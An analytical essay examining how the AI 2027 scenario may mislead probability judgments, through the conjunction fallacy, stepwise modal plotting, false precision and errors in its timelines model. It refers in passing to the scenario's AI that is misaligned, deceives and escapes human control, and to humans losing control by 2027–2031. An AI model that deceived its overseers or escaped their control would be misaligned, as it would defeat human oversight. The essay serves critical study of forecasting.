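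Readers of AI 2027 can estimate how often its events would happen, rather than ask whether the story is plausible. They can picture 100 futures that begin in April 2025 and ask in how many a company has a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They can then ask in how many of those the AI is misaligned, and in how many of that second group it escapes control. The figures will still be guesses, but each can be no larger than the one before.

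### Support theory and Tetlock's experts

The shorter statement can also mislead. People asked about a flood may think only of rain and forget earthquakes, in which case their 2.2% estimate would be too low and the students who read about California would be closer to the truth. The conjunction rule shows that the two answers can't both be right, but not which is more accurate.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler put this into a general form in 1994, which they called support theory. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis A against its alternative B is

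P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose that A can happen in exactly two ways, A₁ and A₂, which exclude each other. Under the theory, s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). A description that names both ways gets at least as much support as one that doesn't, and judging the two separately can give a higher total. Tversky and Koehler call naming the parts "unpacking". The inequality sets no lower limit on s(A), so the support for "flood" can be lower than the support for one particular kind of flood, as seems to have happened among the students.

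A hypothetical reader, asked whether AI will escape human control by 2030, finds support of 10 for yes and 40 for no, and so answers 20%. The reader then reads AI 2027, whose account of a company, a theft, a committee vote and a deception raises the support for yes to 25. The answer rises to 25/65, or 38%, because the scenario unpacks "yes" and leaves "no" as one undescribed possibility. If the reader then spent as long considering how a chip shortage, a war, a stall in research or a strict new law could prevent that outcome, and this raised the support for no to 100, the answer would return to 20%.

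The theory doesn't determine whether 20% or 38% is the better answer. The higher estimate may be better if the reader had overlooked real ways for AI to escape control. A more useful test is whether the same person's probabilities for all the competing futures still add up to 100%.

Philip Tetlock, who had collected political forecasts from experts for about two decades, applied that test to specialists in exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan, which he reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts gave probabilities to broad outcomes, such as Canada holding together or breaking up, and judged them again after working through detailed scenarios for each. The scenarios raised the probabilities of many outcomes, including unlikely ones, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. Support theory explains this, because the experts unpacked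 one possibility after another and found more support for each.

Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones and criticise their own views. Foxes were the better forecasters overall, but the scenarios inflated their probability estimates more. A summary of the book by the investment research site CXO Advisory lists this as the danger of open-mindedness. Foxes gave some credit to every scenario, including those that hedgehogs could dismiss for not fitting their one big idea. If the same holds for AI, an account like AI 2027 will have the most influence on people who readily take unfamiliar possibilities seriously, whose judgement is otherwise the most reliable.

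*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, explains that forecasters should estimate how likely an event is if their view of the world is right and how likely it is if that view is wrong, then weight each estimate by the probability of that case. Tetlock also found that few experts did this without prompting. A reader absorbed in AI 2027 can easily consider only the case where the scenario is right. Suppose a reader gives AI 2027 a 30% chance of being broadly right about how AI develops, and puts the probability of an AI takeover by 2030 at 50% if it is right and 5% if it is wrong. The overall probability is 15% plus 3.5%, or 18.5%, well below the 50% that seems natural to someone absorbed in the story.

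### From one sentence to a long story

Tversky and Kahneman applied their results to scenarios. They accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warned that using them as the main way to assess probabilities "can be highly misleading", because a detailed sequence of linked events may seem more probable than a few of those events alone. They gave the example of a lawyer who fills in unknown facts with guesses about motive and method, which makes the case more coherent but can only make it less probable. *Conjunction Fallacy* raises the same objection to futurists' predictions and asks readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds to each one.

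The experiments don't match AI 2027 exactly, because the clauses they added contained no evidence. The forecasters in Istanbul already knew that Russia might invade Poland, and the question gave them no new reason to expect it. AI 2027 does offer evidence in its trend data and supplements, and a reader who raises their estimate because that evidence persuades them isn't committing the conjunction fallacy. The well-documented early chapters may also make the 2027 chapters, which have much less evidence behind them, seem more credible, but none of these experiments tested that.

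Added detail could also make a scenario less believable. Tversky and Kahneman found that people rarely judged a combination more likely than one of its parts when the parts clashed. Few people would think Bill is more likely to be bored by music and play jazz than to be bored by music. A scenario with dozens of steps has many chances to include one that a given reader finds absurd. Each unlikely event in the AI 2027 scenario gave Marcus another reason to doubt it, though the same events may have made it more convincing to a more sympathetic reader.

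Measuring readers' probabilities before and after they read a scenario would be stronger evidence than analogy. A handful of searches found no study that did this for AI 2027 or any comparable AI scenario, but three studies come close.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), the study closest to this subject, surveyed 111 AI experts and gave each one of four readings at random. One reading came from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. Another was an ordinary *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned no such danger. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more worried on average, but the data were too weak to establish an effect, and the scenario and the magazine article drew similar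 responses. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. One respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Many of these experts already had firm views, and the general public may be easier to persuade.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans without a computing background read excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the central question in AI 2027. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described machines in human terms. The wording made little difference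 to their opinions. This is mild evidence that lively wording alone is not enough to change minds, although the comparison varied only the wording and included no story.

Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people for probabilities, which neither of those studies did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports their survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine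 people raised their estimate and six lowered it.

Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This fits the work on imagination, since a description would most affect people who had never pictured how AI might cause a catastrophe. Ordinary learning would produce the same pattern. Participants as a whole also became more confident in their answers.

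The event was a talk that presented arguments rather than a scenario, and it had no comparison group. The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. Even so, the survey shows that an hour of listening can shift stated probabilities. To measure how AI 2027 affects readers' estimates, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read the scenario, a plain summary of the same evidence, or neither, and then ask them all how likely the same outcomes are, described without the story's details. Any difference between the scenario and summary groups would measure the effect of presenting the evidence as a story.

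## The most likely next step and the most likely date

Writing a forecast as a story can also mislead its writers, especially about dates. The AI 2027 team wrote its story forwards, one period at a time. If a writer chooses the most likely next event at each point, the story tends to reach its ending too early, even if the writer identifies that event correctly every time.

### Adding up the likeliest durations

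The cause is the lopsided uncertainty about how long things take. A stage of research that should last six months can finish at most six months sooner than that, but it can overrun by years. Statisticians often describe such durations with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows the familiar bell curve. It depends on two numbers, the centre of that curve (μ) and its width (σ), which give three summary figures:

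mode = exp(μ − σ²)

median = exp(μ)

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

The mode is the most likely duration, and the mean is the average over many repetitions. Because σ² is positive, the mode is always shorter than the median and the mean is always longer.

Suppose a scenario has four stages, each of which must finish before the next begins. Each stage has a median duration of 6 months and a σ of 0.8, so it lasts between 2.7 and 13.4 months about two-thirds of the time. For now, the durations are independent.

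| Months | One stage | Four single-stage figures added up | Actual distribution of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3.2 | 13 | about 24 |
| Median | 6 | 24 | about 30 |
| Mean | 8.3 | 33 | 33 |

The distribution of a sum of lognormal durations has no exact formula, so the mode and median in the last column come from a standard approximation that treats the total as a single lognormal with the same mean and variance.

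If a writer gives each of the four stages its most likely length, the story ends after 13 months. The most likely total is nearly twice as long, and the project has only about a 2% chance of finishing within 13 months. Each estimate is correct, but each stage has only a 21% chance of finishing within its most likely time, and a 13-month finish requires all four to go about that quickly. The stage means add up to the project's mean, but the medians add up to about six months less than its median.

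Greater uncertainty about each stage makes the scenario move faster, which worsens the error. If σ were 1.2 instead of 0.8, the four modes would add up to less than six months, although each stage would still have a median of six months.

Real stages are not independent, because one stage finishing quickly is evidence that later ones will too. The next table repeats the calculation for different degrees of dependence, measured by the correlation between the logarithms of any two stages' durations.

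| Correlation between stages | Stepwise path | Likeliest total | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | about 24 | about 30 |
| 0.5 | 11 months | about 18 | about 27 |
| Perfect | 13 months | 13 | 24 |

With perfect correlation, all four stages take equally long, and the stepwise path ends at the most likely date, which is still 11 months before the median. Partial correlation makes the most likely total shorter, but it also shortens the stepwise path. A first stage of 3.2 months is fast, so anyone who takes it as given should expect the next stage to be fast too. Applied consistently, the method gives the four stages 3.2, 2.7, 2.4 and 2.2 months.

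Stages sometimes run in parallel, which can make a forecast date too early or too late. If four independent tracks with these same durations run at once and all must finish, the median wait is about 13 months, although the most likely length of each is 3.2. If only one of the four has to finish, the median wait is 2.7 months, and a writer who follows a single track will probably put the date too late. AI development includes both cases, because a company needs chips, electricity and better algorithms together, while several rival companies pursue the same milestone and only one has to reach it. The method tends to put the ending too early, but the size of that bias depends on the structure of the story.

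### Events that are never likely this month

A scenario built by choosing the most likely next step also leaves out surprises. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one over 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

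The uneventful history, at 48%, is still more probable than any other single history. A history whose only extraordinary event falls in the ninth month, for instance, has a probability of about 1.5%. The uneventful version is therefore the best guess about the exact sequence, though it will be wrong slightly more often than right.

Lifland said that the team had tried to avoid a story in which too little happens, but had probably not gone far enough. "Maybe we should have sampled more crazy things happening," he told AXRP. Sampling means drawing events at random according to their probabilities, instead of always choosing the most likely one. In the 3% example, a writer who sampled would include 0.7 extraordinary events on average in two years, while the stepwise writer would include none. The drawback, Lifland said, is that critics can point to any such event and correctly call it very unlikely.

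A commenter in a forum discussion of AI 2027 gave an extreme example of this problem, a random image in which each pixel has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most likely image is completely black, but nearly every 10,000-pixel image generated this way will have about 4,900 white pixels. The commenter suggested choosing a quantity that matters, such as the number of breakthroughs by a certain date, and finding its most likely value instead of the most likely complete scenario.

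Choosing the most likely event at each step may not even produce the most likely complete scenario. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of leaving AI companies alone and a 40% chance of taking control of them. If it leaves them alone, two outcomes each have a 50% chance. If it takes control, one outcome has a 90% chance. This method produces a scenario in which the government leaves the companies alone, which has a 30% probability once the outcome is included. The scenario in which the government takes control and the 90% outcome follows has a 36% probability.

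The result also depends on how the writer divides up the possibilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that an advanced AI has the goals its makers intended, and a 10% chance to each of six unintended goals. A writer who picks the most likely of the seven possibilities will describe an AI with the intended goals. A writer who first decides whether the AI is misaligned will choose misalignment, by 60% to 40%, and then pick one of the six unintended goals.

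In the same forum discussion, one of the scenario's authors said that the team had made the high-level choice first. They did the same with algorithmic advances. No particular advance is likely in any particular month, so choosing the most likely outcome month by month might have produced a story with no breakthroughs. The team assumed that some breakthroughs would come before the superhuman coder and picked the ones that seemed most probable, which is why the scenario includes neuralese recurrence.

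This correction was sensible, and it means that AI 2027 isn't a pure stepwise path, but the team applied it unevenly. The story includes breakthroughs that speed AI up because the team expected some to happen. It leaves out the market crash and the war over Taiwan, even though by the team's own reasoning at least one such disruption was also likely.

### A story without accidents

In his essay for MIRI, Harms concluded from the scenario's unrealistic smoothness that the modal narrative, the single most likely one, has humans losing control around the end of 2027, while the median narrative has it happening around 2030 or 2031. Forecasts of general AI on the public forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold were similar, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

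Harms didn't think adding a few shocks would solve this. The story's overall strangeness would be more realistic, but its details would be less so, because those particular shocks probably won't happen. Marcus had objected that the scenario contains too many unlikely events, and Harms that it contains too few. Any single story will be open to one of these objections, because it can only show that something unlikely will happen by including a specific unlikely event.

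Harms expected more disorder in his own month-by-month commentary on the scenario. He thought it fairly likely that China would at least have blockaded Taiwan by August 2027, and he expected the disruption to chip supplies to delay Agent-4. He became less confident about the delay after Greenblatt pointed out that chip production problems would slow AI only after a lag. In the story Harms considers most likely, humans still lose control mostly in 2028, only slightly later than in AI 2027.

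Harms deliberately added chaos to his story, which moved it by about a year at most, but his modal and median narratives are three or four years apart. Most of that gap must come from futures quite different from the story, which a few accidents in the plot wouldn't represent. Examples include firm regulation and a collapse of civilisation, which Harms mentioned among the things that could slow AI most.

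Harms predicted that people would look back on AI 2027 and think it had been too fast, because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway. He thought this was unavoidable, since many readers don't understand how predictions work, but he wished the warning about it had been more visible than a footnote. The team added a warning to the introduction in November 2025.

The prediction is fair within limits. The invented forecaster in the earlier table gave odds of three to one that the superhuman coder would arrive after 2027, so if 2027 ended without one, we might learn little about the forecaster's skill. This defence weakens as the delay grows. The forecaster also gave an 80% chance of arrival by the end of 2035, so if the coder still hadn't appeared by then, readers would be right to think the forecaster had expected it too soon.

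### The planning fallacy

Harms also compared the team's method to planning a piece of software or a bike shed, where imagining the most plausible next step leads to the planning fallacy. *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 report for the Pentagon's research agency, described this error and its cause. Scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long their projects will take, even after missing many earlier deadlines. Wishful thinking sometimes explains this, but people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

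Kahneman and Tversky blamed what they called the internal approach, in which a planner thinks about the parts of the particular project. A building will be ready on time only if suppliers deliver their materials, workers don't strike and the weather is normal. Each kind of trouble is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, as in Lifland's example. Kahneman and Tversky recommended an external approach, in which the planner ignores how the plan might fail and looks at how long similar projects usually take.

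Kahneman and Tversky also thought that adding an allowance for delay was rarely enough, because the first estimate acts as an anchor. This warning applies less to AI 2027's authors, who began with Kokotajlo's overall judgement about the date, than to readers who take the story as the normal course of events and add a year or two for delays.

The external approach is hard to use for AI, since nobody has ever built a superhuman coder. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, have little or no record of similar cases to draw on. They suggested that a change of units sometimes helps. For example, a forecaster may find it hard to compare the costs of two unrelated development projects but can still compare the percentages by which they went over budget.

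For AI, this would mean collecting earlier dated forecasts and measuring how late or early the events were. The missed promises about driverless cars that Marcus cites are a start, but he chose only failures. Some of Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions, such as the one about Diplomacy, gave dates that were too late. A useful record would have to include forecasts of both kinds, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out.

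For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. Those who finished had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their own prediction. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished even by then. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did.

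In another of their experiments, students said their thoughts aloud while estimating when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans and how the work would go, and only 3% were about problems that might arise. They hardly mentioned past delays. The bias disappeared in a later experiment when the researchers told students to connect their past experience to the new prediction. Later studies listed in *Backward planning* found the same underestimation in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

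It's less clear that this research applies to AI 2027, because it predicts other people's work. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish a task, the observers gave dates that were too late, and they made more use of the person's past record than the person did. AI 2027's forecasters also lacked the usual motive for optimism, since they thought the likelier ending of their story was a catastrophe.

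On the other hand, Buehler and his co-authors suggested that observers turn to past records partly because they know too little about someone else's plans to imagine the work in detail. The AI 2027 team spent months imagining an invented company's work in detail, from the inside, so they may have lost some of an observer's usual protection. This is only a guess, because no experiment in the paper tested observers who had written a long story about the task.

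In another forum discussion, one defender of the scenario compared it to a project that the planner expects to take six months. The steps the planner writes out add up to only four months, and the other two are for delays, only some of which the planner can foresee. The six-month figure is better for someone who needs to know when the project will finish, while the four-month list is more useful to a colleague looking for mistakes in the plan. Another participant replied that 2028 to 2031 must then be what happens when things go as expected, and 2027 what happens when every improvement arrives without a roadblock. The analogy does imply this, which is hard to reconcile with calling the four-month version a best guess.

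### Two meanings of "mode"

People who call AI 2027 a modal scenario may mean that the story follows a stepwise path, with the most likely next event at every point, which is how Harms described the project's method. Or they may mean that 2027 is the peak of a forecaster's distribution over years. These can differ greatly, as in the four-stage example, where the stepwise path ended after 13 months and the distribution peaked at about 24.

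The AI Futures Project claims to give the most likely date. In its November 2025 note, it applied the word "modal" to the year, not the plot. Lifland told AXRP that everyone on the team had seen 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal one. In the forum discussion about choosing events, the author who took part said that "mode" referred only to the most likely year for a superhuman coder, and that the idea wasn't well defined for most of the plot.

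Lifland similarly told AXRP that listing the most likely thing at each point might give a degenerate result. He said the team never worked out exactly what it was optimising for, beyond including as much detail as it could while keeping the story plausible.

The 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's overall view when the writing began, not from adding up the most likely length of each stage. That arithmetic therefore can't show that the date was too early, but it does help explain why the builders lose time in hardly any month of the plot.

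Naming a most likely year is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because the answer depends on how the forecaster divides the calendar. For the invented forecaster, 2027 is the most likely single year. If the years are grouped in pairs, 2026–27 has a probability of 25% and 2028–29 has 27%, so the later period becomes the most likely, although the median does not change.

The AI Futures Project uses yet another label for the pace of events within 2027. In the box before January 2027, it calls the year's progress, from AIs that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AIs that surpass all humans at everything, "roughly our median guess", and adds that this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. Five times faster would shorten the process by less than ten months, while five times slower would lengthen it by four years. If those limits are the 10th and 90th percentiles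 of a lognormal distribution, which the project doesn't specify, the most likely duration would be only about two and a half months. Using modes throughout would then have made the end of the story much faster.

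## Exact dates and figures on uncertain estimates

AI 2027 assigns a month to each milestone in 2027, although its authors thought the year's events could plausibly take five times as long, or a fifth of the time. Critics can call this false precision, which means stating a date or figure more exactly than the evidence allows.

The scenario gives exact figures as well as months. Its side panel for late 2026 lists 38 gigawatts of power for the world's AI and 6 gigawatts for OpenBrain alone, with AI taking up 2.5% of American generating capacity. It also lists OpenBrain's revenue as $35 billion and its spending on computing as $40 billion. In the text, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. In July, 25% of Americans approve of the company, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure.

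The authors had much better evidence for some of these figures than for others. The computing figures for 2026 rest on the team's compute forecast and past trends. No supplement covers public opinion, so an approval rating two years ahead can only be a guess. The text does not distinguish between the two kinds of figure. Whether the 2026 figures came true is separate from whether the authors had grounds for such exact ones in April 2025.

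### The fivefold band

The table applies the authors' band to their four milestones. It counts from 1 January 2027, puts each milestone in the middle of its month, and stretches or shrinks the whole year evenly.

| Milestone | In the story | Five times faster | Five times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Better than the best humans at all AI research tasks | August 2027 | February 2027 | February 2030 |
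| Vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | March 2027 | May 2031 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | March 2027 | October 2031 |

By the scenario's own estimates, the December milestone could plausibly fall anywhere in a span of more than four and a half years. Even that range assumes that AI has reached the scenario's level by January 2027, which was itself uncertain.

The months still give some information about the order and spacing of events. AI Futures Project expected the first step after the superhuman coder to take about five months and the last step, to superintelligence, about one. It could have conveyed this by numbering the months from the start of the process instead of naming calendar months. Its charts of how long each step might take assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so any support for that date has to come from the separate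 timelines forecast.

### Does the timelines model support a month?

The forecast starts from work by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR timed skilled people on software tasks and tested AIs on the same tasks. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024.

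The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends this trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It begins with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while the other main forecaster thought that a month and a half would be enough. Each gave a little under half of the probability to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and most of the rest to a constant doubling time. On the accelerating curve, the time needed for n doublings is

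4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months.

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so after 45 months the horizon is infinite. The next table gives the time from the start until the horizon reaches each threshold, counting 2,000 working hours to a year. It leaves out two later steps in the model, in which AI speeds up research and extra months are added for making the coder fast and cheap.

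| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

With Lifland's threshold, changing only the curve moves the date by three years. The date also depends on the doubling time, for which the forecasters' 80% range was 2.5 to 9 months. With a constant doubling time and the ten-year threshold, the ends of that range give 41 and 147 months.

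In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal reviewed the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and noticed that the 45-month limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user had already changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

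*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, argues that if the horizon were really that short, the current doubling time should be much longer too, because the ease of each doubling depends on how capable the AIs already are. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, since nobody would believe that combination of values. However, the date still depends heavily on the doubling time and the 10% figure, and the original model treated the 10% as certain. At 8% the horizon would become infinite after 56 months, and at 12% after 37.5 months.

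Lifland added uncertainty about this figure in an update that June, and later tested it against his own sense of how hard coding tasks are. He judged that each doubling should be about 7% easier than the last when he compared tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and 30% easier when he compared weeks with years. He didn't consider these estimates strong evidence, but they were among the best he had, and one is about four times the other.

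AI 2027 argued that if a general AI ever arrives that can do every task a human expert can do, at any length, its time horizon will be infinite by definition, so horizons must at some point grow faster than a constant doubling time allows. The critic titotal doubted that an infinite horizon was a sensible target, because even a thousand-year horizon would require an extraordinarily powerful system. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that the curve eventually bends upwards, not when it starts to bend or how sharply, and the month of the superhuman coder depends on both.

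METR's measurements couldn't settle this either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the same 11 data points, and both matched the past almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six defensible curves, with superhuman coders arriving in less than a year, in ten years or never. The authors agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited their own blog.

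### What the corrections did to the date

The most consequential error came to light when titotal ran the model backwards. The model assumes that AI assistance multiplies the speed of research by about 1.1 at the start and, with Lifland's values, by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. When run back to 2022, it gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. This happened because the code interpolated incorrectly between the two values. Halfway through, it used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is about 3.1. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the gain above 1, which gives a halfway multiplier of about 1.9 (the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, plus 1).

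Correcting this one line of reasoning delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months, which is as long as the scenario takes to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence.

Other changes followed, some prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson. Together they moved the median of the simpler method, with Lifland's values, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Over the 33 months from April 2025, that averages 1.7% a month before the corrections and 0.9% after them. Both figures are compatible with calling 2027 a serious possibility, but they give no reason to prefer March to July. The authors paid both critics $500 and described such revisions as normal in a young field. If a shift of more than two years is normal, a date given to the month implies more accuracy than the model has.

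The forecasters preferred their second, more complicated method. It first forecasts when AIs will match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, and then adds estimates for several gaps between that test and real work. The published document fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which predicted that AIs would reach this level between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal found that the simulation never used this curve. The forecasters had entered their own ranges instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

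The authors replied that they had published those ranges, with reasons for departing from the curve. They are right, and titotal withdrew a claim that they had left this information out. The authors have since clarified the wording. Still, a reader who saw the fitted curve would have thought the test scores influenced the result much more than they did.

### Which came first, the date or the model

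Kokotajlo wrote in a forum comment, after comparing memories with Lifland, that the team had worked on the scenario and the supplements in parallel for months and kept editing both. He said the 2027 date, his median when they began, was based on arguments about how far companies could improve AIs by training them on longer tasks, and on a crude early version of what became the second method. The finished timelines model and other new evidence later moved his median to 2028.

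By then the story was nearly complete. In the LessWrong discussion of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, an AI 2027 author recalled that it was too late to move everything back a year, "so we just published it anyway". The compute numbers were less important and easier to change because, as Lifland told AXRP, adjusting them had little effect on the plot.

The scenario's website describes it as "informed" by trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback, which is accurate. The box summarising the timelines model has a stronger title, "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027", which most readers will take to mean that the model produced the date. With Lifland's values, the model's two methods had medians of August 2027 and December 2028, both later than early 2027. A title claiming only that early 2027 was plausible would have described the research fairly.

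Kokotajlo also said that the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. Using a model to check a judgement is legitimate, but the check is useful only if it could have failed. This one had little chance of failing, because the forecasters could choose among curves that fitted the data equally well but led to very different dates. They still considered 2027 plausible after the corrections. The supplement usefully sets out the assumptions under which 2027 is possible, but it is weak evidence that those assumptions are true.

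### The case for exact figures

The introduction to AI 2027 describes claims about the future as "often frustratingly vague" and sets out to be as quantitative as possible. Lifland told AXRP that a vague forecaster is more likely to be right, but a detailed one offers specific hypotheses that other people can examine. For example, an energy analyst can measure the error in the prediction that AI will use 38 gigawatts in 2026, which is more useful to a power company than the almost certain prediction that AI will use far more electricity in a few years.

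The panel also lets readers check its figures against others in the story. It puts 33 of the world's 38 gigawatts in the United States. In the chapter on mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, which would need at least 4 or 5 gigawatts because its chips are older. That leaves almost nothing for the rest of the world. The figures may count different things, but readers would not have noticed the discrepancy if the panel had read "mostly in America".

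The timelines model is the best evidence for this argument. Its authors published the code with a value for every assumption, so a critic could run it backwards and find the error. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, reports that its author had tried the code and set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero, finding it suspicious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thanked titotal and joked that the way to get such criticism is "to post the wrong answer (at length) on the internet". If the model's authors had written only that 2027 seemed possible, they might have relied on the same doubtful assumptions without anyone being able to find them.

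Lifland gave a further reason in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Someone deciding whether to go to law school pays a large cost now for benefits spread over a career, and those benefits may shrink if general AI arrives soon. A person who refuses to estimate the probability of that still has to decide, and will act as if it were either negligible or large. Lifland would rather see a rough figure, such as a 10% chance that general AI arrives before graduation, and then ask whether law school is still worth it. This is a good argument for giving probabilities, but it doesn't justify specifying the month of an event, since no applicant's choice would depend on whether the superhuman coder arrived in March or June.

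The authors also point out that they stated their uncertainty. The introduction calls the project "an impossible task" and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. In addition to the box before January 2027, a box in October compares guessing the strategy of superhuman AIs to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. Lifland added in a forum reply that the timelines forecast opened with a graph of three forecasts, which showed how much the result depended on who made the forecast.

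This answers the accusation that the authors hid their doubts, but less convincingly for the timelines forecast. That forecast had no explicit warning until after the critique, when they added that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated to add the warning, partly because he feared that people outside the field would conclude that the forecast was useless, and he conceded that this might be motivated reasoning. If a warning makes some readers trust a forecast less, they may simply have trusted it too much before.

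### When an exact figure misleads

Part of the disagreement comes from two conventions for reading numbers. In a laboratory, 38 usually means something between 37.5 and 38.5, so the number of digits shows how precise the measurement is. A forecaster may write 38 for the middle of a wide range and keep the second digit because other calculations use it. Both conventions are valid, but a reader who applies the laboratory convention to such a forecast will greatly overestimate how much the forecaster knew.

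An exact figure does no harm if readers can see that it is a central guess and how far off it might be. AI 2027 comes close to showing this in the box before its January 2027 chapter. The chapter headings would have been just as readable with a note beside them that the year's progress might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

Readers also need to be able to tell where a figure came from. OpenBrain's approval rating has less evidence behind it than almost any other number in the story, but it is nearly harmless in this respect because few people will mistake an opinion poll from the future for a finding.

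A graph in AI 2027's box on the superhuman coder was more misleading. It showed METR's measurements of real AIs with a curve running through them and on to 2027. The curve looked like the output of the timelines model, but titotal showed that it wasn't. The caption had each doubling getting 15% easier instead of the model's 10%, one of the data points was wrong, and the two earliest were missing. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that the curve was simplified and set to reach the superhuman coder at roughly the right time for the story. Lifland had meant to replace it with a real trajectory but ran out of time before publication. The AI 2027 team later found that a coding error had also given the curve the wrong shape.

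The curve therefore illustrated the date and couldn't be evidence for it. When OpenAI's next models landed close to the curve, Alexander still wrote that the result seemed to support one of the team's predictions. Kokotajlo thought it was much too early to judge, but called the new data consistent with the scenario's accelerating trend. The authors apologised for the graph but maintained that the mistake had weakened their case, because the model's own central trajectory was lower in 2025 and the new results would have exceeded it by more. They may be right about that, but they also acknowledged that the results were only minor evidence, mainly for a faster doubling time.

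They conceded that the graph "may have communicated more precision than we intended". In December 2025 they replaced it with one that includes a trajectory from the model itself and others that reach the superhuman coder milestone at Kokotajlo's and Lifland's later median dates.

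## The title "AI 2027" and the authors' later median dates

Critics also think the title misled the public, because the authors named the scenario after a year earlier than any of their own median dates. Whether it did depends partly on what each author believed at the time. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, contains a record of their forecasts going back to 2018.

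### The authors' forecasts since 2024

Each date is a forecast for a particular milestone. The table gives medians only for AGI, which the authors define as "top-expert-dominating AI", a system better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. The superhuman coder is an earlier milestone, and in April 2025 Lifland forecast a gap of one year between it and AGI.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
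|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| Turn of 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

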